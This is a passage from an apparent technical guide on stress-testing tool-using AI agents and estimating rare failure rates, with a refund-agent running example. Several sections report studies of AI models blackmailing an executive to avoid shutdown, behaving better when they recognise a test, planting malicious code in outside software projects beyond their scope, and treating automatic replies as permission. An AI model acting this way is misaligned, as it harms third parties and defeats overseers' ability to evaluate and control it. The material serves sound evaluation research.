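For the refund agent, each $p$ is 0.01, so the failure would arise by chance alone with probability one in a million. The table compares three explanations for the same failure.

| What makes the three replies stale | Probability of C | Average loss per run from C |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent faults | 0.000001 | $0.005 |
| One customer in a thousand, who can set all three and does | 0.001 | $5 |
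| One cache behind all three calls, out of date in 1% of runs | 0.01 | $50 |

If one customer in a thousand is like this, C is a thousand times more likely than by chance. The customer needs a way to do it, such as opening the order in two browser windows, which might make the shop's servers return old records. Once such a method is known, multiplying the separate fault probabilities gives the wrong answer, because the customer sets the three replies together.

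A shared cache would be even worse, and it involves no attacker. The tester could easily miss this in the logs, because each call would still return a stale reply 1% of the time, as with independent faults. The tester has to check whether the stale replies occur in the same runs.

The search may also use information that would not be available to any real cause of a fault, such as which call the agent is about to rely on. To find out whether a failure depends on the fault's exact timing or value, the tester can move the fault by a call or two, or replace the chosen value with a random one of the same kind, and run the agent again. If the agent fails for most positions and values, an ordinary fault could do the same damage. If the agent fails only when a balance of $118.40 changes to exactly $181.40, chance will rarely produce that change, and the tester has to consider who could make it deliberately.

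### When to assume worst-case control

Machine-learning researchers had a similar argument about images. Many papers on adversarial testing studied image changes too small for a person to notice, and justified this work on security grounds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that few real attackers are limited to such small changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and to show that a real attacker might operate under those conditions.

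For a tool-using agent, this requirement removes some failures and adds others. Suppose a search finds that the agent overpays when one field in the payment database has a particular wrong value, and only the database administrator can write to that field. This isn't a realistic attack on the agent, because a dishonest administrator could simply pay themselves, but it may still be a realistic accident. A customer could also deceive the agent just by phoning the shop and lying about a missing parcel, and a test limited to subtle changes in tool replies would never include that case.

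Worst-case control is a reasonable assumption when someone who gains from the failure can choose the disturbance and try again after failing. It is also reasonable when the harm is severe or irreversible and nobody can estimate the probability. In that case, the tester can work out how probable the failure would have to be before a fix is worth its cost:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of the fix per run}}{\text{loss per failure}}$$

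If an extra check that prevents C costs one cent per run, $p^*$ is 0.01 ÷ 5,000, or one in 500,000. Independent faults cause C by coincidence only half that often, so the check isn't worth buying for them alone. But it covers its cost if someone also chooses the three replies in just one run in a million. The shop can't measure a share that small, but it only needs to decide whether the real share is likely to be higher than that.

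This argument is weaker when a fix makes the agent worse at its ordinary work, or when there is still another worst case after every fix. A developer who tries to remove every worst case may end up with an agent that refuses most refunds.

### Whether any agent could have succeeded

A search for failures does not by itself exclude ones that nobody could have prevented, such as the 25 collisions with a stopped car described earlier. Corso and colleagues therefore changed what counts as a failure, in addition to rewarding variety.

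They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. RSS calculates minimum safe distances from each party's speed, response time and braking ability. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the rules define a proper response, such as braking at or above a certain rate. For a run $\tau$, let $f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)$ be the share of time steps in which the car's response is improper. Only collisions above a chosen threshold then count as failures:

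$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau : \tau \in E \ \text{and}\ f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

They tested this in a scenario with one pedestrian. They trained a search with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each search. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, which is a problem an engineer can address.

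Corso and colleagues' reward formula probably contains a sign error, so anyone copying the method should check it. They assume that runs with more improper driving are closer to a collision, so the search should get a higher reward for them. As printed, however, the formula subtracts the share of improper driving from the reward for a run that doesn't count as a failure, which would steer the search away from bad driving.

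For the refund agent, the rules might be "read the balance again if its timestamp is over an hour old" and "check the ledger before telling a customer that a refund failed". The agent breaks the second rule in failure B, so B still counts as a failure. If the stale balance in failure A has no timestamp, the agent breaks neither rule. The search won't count A, so the tester should keep a separate list of such tool faults.

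When a language model writes the disturbances, the search can also turn a fair task into an unfair one. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an editing model rewrite questions about a supplied text until another model gave answers that the text didn't support. An expert checked 50 of the rewritten questions. Of these, 43 could still be answered from the text, but only 35 of those 43 didn't ask for outside information. The editing model had also often deleted instructions to rely on the text or to admit that it was insufficient. Such instructions appeared in 86% of the original questions and 64% of the rewritten ones.

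Of 219 rewritten questions that passed stricter checks, 89 (41%) still led to unsupported claims, so some of the failures were real. The researchers say their scores measure vulnerability under pressure, not how often a model invents things in ordinary use.

### Whether the simulator or the checker produced it

The same experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. When the search looked for answers that add unsupported information, it succeeded on 71% of questions with one small model as the judge and on 46% with another. The judge also guides the rewriting, so the two searches didn't produce the same questions, but a tester who had used only one judge would not have known how heavily the result depended on it.

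A simulator can also make a task easier than intended, which matters when the worry is that the model will succeed. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models gained control in every run they completed. AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step by disguising their connections as coming from inside the network. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's defences because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines, and no security staff were watching. Measuring how much the router error helped the models would require repeating the test with the router fixed.

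Reading the tool replies in the failing run will reveal many faults in the test environment. To catch faults like an emulated ledger that loses a payment, the tester can also replay the disturbance in a second environment that someone else built, or at least one that runs different code.

### Scenarios built to leave few acceptable options

Some of the best-known failures of language-model agents come from scenarios that researchers wrote by hand to pressure the agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80% or more.

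It is hard to say how likely such a situation is, because it requires a threat to the agent, a damaging secret and an unsupervised email account all at once. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately limited the agent's options and placed the important facts unusually close together. Lynch also said publicly that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The 96% rate therefore comes from a scenario chosen because Claude failed in it. The rates for other companies' models are less biased in this way because the researchers had not tuned the scenario on them.

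Critics doubted that the models believed such stories. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *the void* (2025), had already argued that an earlier Anthropic blackmail scenario was so contrived that a model would treat it as fiction and play the part it suggested. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily read human motives into behavior.

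Lynch and colleagues defended the design by saying that they wanted to find a possible failure before it did any damage. They said that the models generally preferred ethical options when available, and that they knew of no such failure in real use. Their best argument is that the agent could have behaved acceptably by doing nothing, so the blackmail was avoidable, unlike the collision with the stopped car.

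In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) later reran the blackmail scenario with ten models and gave the agent somewhere to report its concerns, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. The average rate of blackmail fell from about 39% to about 1%. So the behavior depended heavily on the lack of an acceptable outlet, and a company using such agents can provide one.

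The original study also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This is evidence that the model wasn't just playing along with an obvious fiction. It doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, because the choice to blackmail might instead have affected how the model described the situation.

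### Whether the agent took the situation for real

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models conversations from tests and from real use, and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

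Recognising a test can make an agent behave better than it would in use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as hiding information or underperforming on purpose. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. By intervening on those remarks, the researchers found that awareness of a test lowered the rate of covert actions and unawareness raised it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when nothing suggests a test.

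The opposite can also happen when an agent decides that no real person will be harmed. In the AISI incident described earlier, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public project and described the real people it was deceiving as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that belief mattered.

The researchers started from the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks work partly from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated every tool reply. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

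After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its stated belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attack. Its reasons for that belief were also often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use those assistants too.

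Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers suspect improved partly because it noticed more often that someone might be testing its alignment. The gap between what the models said and what they did was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The maintainer in this follow-up was in fact simulated, so a model that said so was correct.

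Critics of AISI's original evaluation thought the set-up explained the behavior. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no misuse filters attacked real targets. AISI said its design choices had encouraged the behavior, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Even if the frequency is not typical, this failure can happen outside a simulation, because it happened to real people.

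Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has said that its environment is simulated. That seems right for judging whether a failure is possible, since an agent that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones can hurt them. But the test may overstate how often the failure would happen in use, because an agent may conclude that its environment is simulated much less often in a real office than in a test.

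### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test based on that summer's incidents. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, in simulated cyber-security challenges where every earlier attempt had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They measured how often the model tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in outside software that the target uses.

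A language model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behavior. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the tool replies in a version of Petri, so the model being tested could not reach any real system. The researchers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model itself would do.

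Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The researchers tested the effect of clearer instructions only in the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. With the standard instructions, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence, which said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, prevented most of these failures but not all, reducing the count to 4 of 49.

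Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of the runs in these ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to continue and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A person reading the request would presumably have refused. The automatic reply may therefore have caused some of the failures, though unattended agents in real use can receive similar messages.

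To apply the result to the product that customers use, a tester needs two more numbers:

$$P(\text{unblocked attempt}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{safeguards miss} \mid \text{attempt})$$

AISI's test addresses only the middle term. If one task in 100,000 created such a situation and the safeguards missed 1% of attempts (both figures are invented), about three attempts would go unblocked in 100 million tasks. The test gives no evidence about the safeguards, because they were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behavior, but also thought the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

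OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company monitors all tool use by the released model for misaligned behavior. It also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This finding and AISI's can both be true, because ordinary coding tasks rarely leave the agent with no legitimate way forward, while AISI's scenarios nearly always do. A company that uses Astra for routine programming should therefore give more weight to OpenAI's figure, and one that leaves it unsupervised for days on a very hard security task should give more weight to AISI's.

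Some people doubt the favourable results. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, did not find it encouraging that specific bad behaviours fell from a high rate to almost zero. He thought this suggested that OpenAI had fixed particular problems without changing what caused them. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in hard security problems. One of its reasons is that the model may have recognised the test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added to it that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

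Recognising the simulation could instead have made AISI's 29% too high as an estimate of what Astra would do in the same situation in real use, though nobody yet knows by how much. Souly and colleagues believe that some of Astra's attacks may have happened because it had detected signs of a simulation. In some runs it found real mistakes in the simulation, such as a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, while in others it wrote that the maintainer was a real person.

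### Measuring and improving realism

To check whether a model recognized that it was being tested, most testers read its reasoning for remarks about tests. This is easy, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count of such remarks is therefore weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognize a test than it would be for an older model.

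Changing an agent's belief that it is being tested gives better evidence than counting its remarks about being tested, because it shows whether the belief affects the behavior. Testers can add evidence that the situation is real, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, or intervene on the agent's reasoning, as the Apollo and OpenAI team did. With access to the model's internals, they can also suppress the features that represent suspicion of a test. In 2025, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had rarely misbehaved in tests like the blackmail scenario but had often remarked that they looked artificial. Suppressing the features made it misbehave somewhat more in some tests.

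The other approach is to remove the clues. For the Astra test, AISI gave the simulating model small tools for things it tended to get wrong, such as file hashes. When Astra pointed out an inconsistency, the simulating model could go back and rewrite its reply. Most runs began from a summary of earlier work, so the simulating model didn't have to invent days of history turn by turn. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of part of their investigation because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust the results.

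Using real software doesn't guarantee a convincing test either. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can also guess that it is being tested.

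Ordinary fault tests probably have less of this problem, because a stale balance or a timeout looks the same in a test as in use. But the surroundings can still reveal that it is a test, for example through details that would look odd in a real shop, such as a customer called Test User, an empty order history or a tool that fails on 40% of its calls. A tester can measure whether this matters by comparing two versions of the shop, one with these clues and one built from anonymised real orders with fault rates close to those in the logs. For a fair comparison, both versions need the same faults at the same calls. The version with the clues can have extra faults, but only on calls that don't affect the outcome. Seeing a difference takes many runs. With 100 runs of each version, failure rates of 20% and 12% would differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

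## Estimating how often the agent will fail

Suppose a search has found failure C (three stale replies), and the tester has confirmed that it could happen in the real shop. This doesn't show how often it happens, because the search chose the three stale replies. Similarly, an attack success rate of 30% doesn't show how often attacks will make the refund agent fail, because that also depends on how often anyone attacks it. To estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, the tester has to draw disturbances at their ordinary rates or correct the estimate for using different rates.

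### Two sources of chance

For the deterministic refund agent, the failure rate was the total probability of the disturbances that make it fail. An agent that samples its output may fail in only some of the runs with the same disturbances, so its failure rate averages over both the disturbances and the sampling:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x}) \; P(\text{fail} \mid \mathbf{x})$$

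Here $p(\mathbf{x})$ comes from the disturbance model, and $P(\text{fail} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the share of runs with disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ in which the agent fails. Suppose a version of the refund agent samples its output and overpays in 60% of runs with a stale balance and 0.2% of other runs. If 1% of runs have a stale balance, its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.8%. About a quarter of the failures happen without a stale balance, so a tester who studied only that disturbance would miss them.

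Many safety tests vary the input but sample only one or a few outputs for each, so they can miss rare harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

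For a fixed number of runs, the tester gets the most accurate estimate of the overall failure rate by drawing new disturbances for every run. Repeating the same disturbances helps the tester find out whether a few of them nearly always cause a failure or many of them occasionally do.

### Direct sampling

The simplest method is to draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run the agent $n$ times and count the share of runs that fail. If the true rate is $P$, the typical error due to chance is

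$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\text{SE}}{P} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, however rare they are. That means about 9,100 runs for all the refund agent's failures together and 100 million for C alone. The lowest average in the *ProbeAgent* tests was 112,000 input tokens per run. Even at that rate, 9,100 runs would use about a billion input tokens, and 100 million runs would use about 11 trillion.

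If no run fails, the tester can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the largest failure rate $P$ that would produce $n$ clean runs at least 5% of the time. It satisfies $(1-P)^n = 0.05$, which gives $P \approx 3/n$, so the bound after 300 runs without a failure is about 1%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. The upper bound there is 0.11%, so there could still be about a thousand cases in a million runs.

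Demonstrating high reliability this way takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide important differences between models. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time. The tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a figure of 99.9%, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%.

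These formulas assume that the runs are independent and represent ordinary use. If the tester uses the same 20 orders for all 9,100 runs, the calculated error doesn't account for how those orders differ from the shop's other orders.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the disturbances that lead to failure more common, then gives each failing run a smaller weight to compensate. If the tester draws disturbances from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the disturbance model $p$, the estimate is

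$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}] \; \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

To estimate C, the tester raises the chance of stale data from 0.01 to 0.3 on calls 2, 3 and 5. Timeouts stay at 0.03, and calls 1 and 4 don't change. C now occurs in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of runs. Each occurrence counts as (0.01/0.3)³, or 1/27,000, of a failure. In 3,600 runs, C should occur about 97 times, so the estimate should be about 97 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 27,000, or one in a million.

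The number of runs follows from a formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). If $r$ is the share of runs that fail under the altered distribution, then

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

where $D$ measures how much the weights differ among failing runs. Every occurrence of C has the same weight, so $D$ is 0. With $r = 0.027$, a relative error of 10% takes about 3,600 runs instead of 100 million.

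This also works for an agent that runs on a company's hosted model. The tester changes only the injector, so the model's own probabilities cancel and the weights depend only on the disturbances. If the three stale replies made a language-model agent fail only half the time, the same accuracy would take about 7,300 runs. Searching for failures beforehand can show which disturbances to make more common.

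The tester should raise as few probabilities as possible. If the tester raises the chance of stale data to 0.3 on every call of a 20-call run, fewer than one run in a thousand will have no stale replies, and each such run will have a weight of over 1,000. A few of these runs could dominate the estimate for any failure that doesn't need stale data.

Checker errors can also distort the estimate more. In the set-up for C, a run with no disturbances has a weight of about 2.9. If the checker wrongly records one such run as C, that error adds as much to the estimate as 79,000 real occurrences. The tester should therefore read the failing runs with the largest weights before trusting the result.

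### When the altered distribution misses a failure

Suppose the shop also loses $5,000 when calls 1 and 4 are both stale, which happens in one run in 10,000, and the tester doesn't know this. The tester has not changed the fault rates on calls 1 and 4, so there is a 70% chance that this failure never appears in the 3,600 runs. If it doesn't appear, the tester will report that large losses occur once in a million runs, with an error of about 10%, when the true rate is about a hundred times higher.

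The estimate can also be too high. If the unknown failure appears once, in a run where the other three calls are normal, that single run raises the estimate to about 8 in 10,000, eight times the true rate.

The calculated error does not show the problem in the first case, because it uses only the failures that appeared. Yang and colleagues note that in their own method, too, the observed weights can look stable while the sampler misses whole groups of failures.

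One precaution is to combine several altered distributions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read, and weights each sample against the mixture of distributions instead of the one that produced it. For the refund agent, a second batch of runs could have a 0.3 chance of stale data on each of calls 1 and 4, and the unknown failure would appear in 9% of that batch. The tester can also run a tenth of the tests at the ordinary fault rates, so that no run has a weight above 10 when weights are calculated against the mixture. Neither precaution finds a failure that requires a disturbance the injector can't produce.

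### Rare failures that come from the model

Even when every tool works, an agent can also fail on rare occasions because its outputs are sampled randomly. Changing the fault rates won't make these failures more common, so researchers change the model instead and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They keep the altered model close to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first part of each answer. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with 10,000 samples.

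They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the refusal. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.02% to 45% with the wording most likely to produce one. A rate measured on a single wording can therefore be a poor guide to how often the model will fail when many people ask for the same thing in different ways.

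Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, penalizing it for moving too far from the original. They tested over 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a text, because the researchers could calculate those probabilities accurately by another method. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10% would take about 10¹¹ ordinary samples. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, their method, including training, used less than 1/800 of the computation that direct sampling needed.

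The method saved much less computing on events that required three tokens in any order, which more closely resemble a failure like C. The saving was about elevenfold for the rarest of these events. For the most common one, with a probability of 0.66%, the method used over 100 times as much computing as direct sampling, because the training used more computing than it saved.

Reichherzer and colleagues study models that developers have trained to make a failure rarer. In their main example, the model writes code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it uses an ordinary comparison whose timing can leak information. Their method, ALE, compares the model before this training ($M$) with the model after it ($N$) and reverses the change:

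$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\right] - \log Z_\alpha$$

Here $u$ is the next token and $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the trained model at $\alpha = -1$ and the earlier one at 0, and at higher values the failure becomes common. In one batch at $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The token probabilities of those 124 samples also show how fast the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, so the researchers can extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to $\alpha = -1$. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, had earlier fitted such a line to separate measurements at several strengths.

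Of 41 ALE estimates for versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling, which were as low as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling on the same batches can be far off when the altered model misses a form of failure. In one coding task, the trained model failed about once in 8,000 samples, but the altered model wrote almost none of the same faulty programs. Importance sampling gave 1.3% of the true rate, while the straight line gave 1.3 times the true rate. In another task, importance sampling gave 11 times the true rate. The line's worst estimates were about an eighth of the true rate and five times the true rate.

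### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For C, the chain is

$$P(C) = P(2 \text{ stale}) \times P(3 \text{ stale} \mid 2 \text{ stale}) \times P(5 \text{ stale} \mid 2, 3 \text{ stale})$$

The tester starts with ordinary runs and keeps the 1% with a stale balance. They restart from saved copies of those runs just after call 2, draw new disturbances for the remaining calls, and keep the 1% in which the limit is stale too. They do the same for the confirmation in a third round. Each round gives an estimated probability of 0.01, so the estimated probability that all three are stale is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

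Estimating the product with a relative error of 10% takes about 29,700 runs per round, or about 89,000 in total. This is far more than importance sampling needs, but less than a thousandth of what direct sampling needs. Later rounds start partway through, so they take less compute. The fault rates stay at their ordinary values throughout.

The tester needs a score that measures progress towards the failure, as in a search for failures. If nobody knows that a stale limit brings the agent closer to a large loss, the tester can't define the second step. Restarting also copies the earlier part of a run. If only three runs reach a stage, all later runs inherit their text, so the results are less independent than those from the same number of separate runs.

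In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) get the score from data instead. They pass each reply through a model trained to recognise unsafe text and measure how close the model's internal state is to the states that unsafe replies produce. They first tried the approach on small changes to images of handwritten digits, where they could reliably estimate the true failure rate from a million direct samples per image. Ordinary subset simulation gave an estimate more than twice the true rate of 0.40%, while the versions with a learned score came very close to it.

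They then estimated how often an attacker would get a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B in a population of mostly harmless users. If a share $\eta$ of users are hostile, they take the rate to be

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) \approx \eta \times P(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{hostile user})$$

When $\eta$ was at least one in a thousand, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. With a different type of attack, the error was about 42% until the researchers recalibrated the score.

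This formula multiplies the attack success rate by $\eta$, so the event is rare only because hostile users are rare. With success rates of 5 to 25%, a tester could estimate the success rate to within 10% by direct sampling in 300 to 1,900 runs, then multiply by $\eta$. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the learned score works than that it is needed to estimate this rate. Under its assumptions, the statistical guarantee in *SCARCE* limits the chance that the estimate is 20 or more times too high to at most 5%, but it does not limit how far too low the estimate can be.

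*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies multilevel splitting, a method closely related to subset simulation, to a language model's internal activations. The method draws those activations from a fitted distribution, so its guarantee holds only to the extent that this distribution matches the real one.

### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

A tester can also look at the worst cases in a small test and project how bad the worst cases will be in a larger number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and fit

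$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

The line predicts the highest score in a larger set of queries. For 100,000 queries, the prediction is the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed. The researchers tested these predictions by using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000.

When the behavior was giving instructions for dangerous substances, the forecast from a line through the top ten scores was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The simpler method underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

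The researchers also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power, but the model only chose between two written answers and did not act in an environment. They note that its answers might not match its behavior in open-ended use. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which would not be true if attackers changed their methods.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that this way of forecasting usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error. But the forecast can be too low if the small test misses a rare group of queries that fail often. For example, a thousand ordinary runs of the refund agent would include about ten losses of $50 and perhaps one of $200. A tester who fitted a line through those losses would not expect one of $5,000, because C involves a different combination of faults.

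### How far these studies apply to agents

| Study | Rarest rates or largest forecast checked | What the tester needs | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | The model's weights | Single text replies |
| Yang and colleagues | About 1 in a billion | The model's weights and a trained copy | Texts of up to 50 tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | A few in 100,000 | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | Short pieces of code |
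| *SCARCE* | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | A judging model's internal states | Text conversations with an attacker |
| Jones and colleagues | Worst case among 90,000 queries | Output probabilities or many samples per query | Text replies and multiple-choice answers |

None of these five studies disturbed a tool environment or tested an agent that acts through tools over several steps. Yang and colleagues explain the need for their method with examples of agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments, but their experiments cover only text.

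Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to conversations, in which a simulated user responds to each output. The weight is the product of the weights of the model's outputs, and the probabilities of the user's replies cancel because the same simulator produces them under both models. The probabilities of tool replies should cancel for the same reason. But an agent may write thousands of tokens in one run, and small differences between the models at each token can multiply into extremely uneven weights. Nobody knows how well the method would work at that length.

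For now, importance sampling over the disturbances is the most practical of these methods for an agent, because it needs no access to the model's internals. But it can't measure a very rare mistake that the agent makes when all its tools work normally. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer once in a million undisturbed runs, a tester using a hosted model can only sample directly, and a few thousand runs without that mistake would show only that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

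### Reporting a rate

A reader can't use a failure rate without knowing the disturbance model used to estimate it. The report should therefore list the fault rates, where they came from and whether faults can last or occur together. It should also identify the exact agent and simulator, define failure and give the number of runs. If the tester used importance sampling, the report should include the altered fault rates too.

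The disturbance model often adds more uncertainty than the limited number of runs. Suppose the tester ran the refund agent 9,100 times and found a failure rate of 1.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.3%. If the disturbance model's 1% rate of stale data comes from a check of 1,000 past replies, of which 10 were stale, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.5 to 1.8%. That uncertainty alone means the agent's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9%. The tester can narrow this range by checking more past replies, but not by running the agent more times.

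The effect on C is much larger because C needs three stale replies. Over the same interval, its rate ranges from about one in 8 million to one in 170,000, so an estimate of one in a million with a 10% error would overstate how precisely the rate is known.

The tester can usually calculate the effect of a new assumption without running the agent again, by giving the recorded runs new weights. If the true rate of stale data is 0.5%, each occurrence of C in the importance-sampling runs counts as (1/60)³ instead of (1/30)³. For the refund agent, the results under several assumptions are:

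| Assumption | Failure rate | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original disturbance model | 1.1% | $0.68 |
| 0.5% of replies are stale | 0.6% | $0.43 |
| 1.8% of replies are stale | 1.9% | $1.11 |
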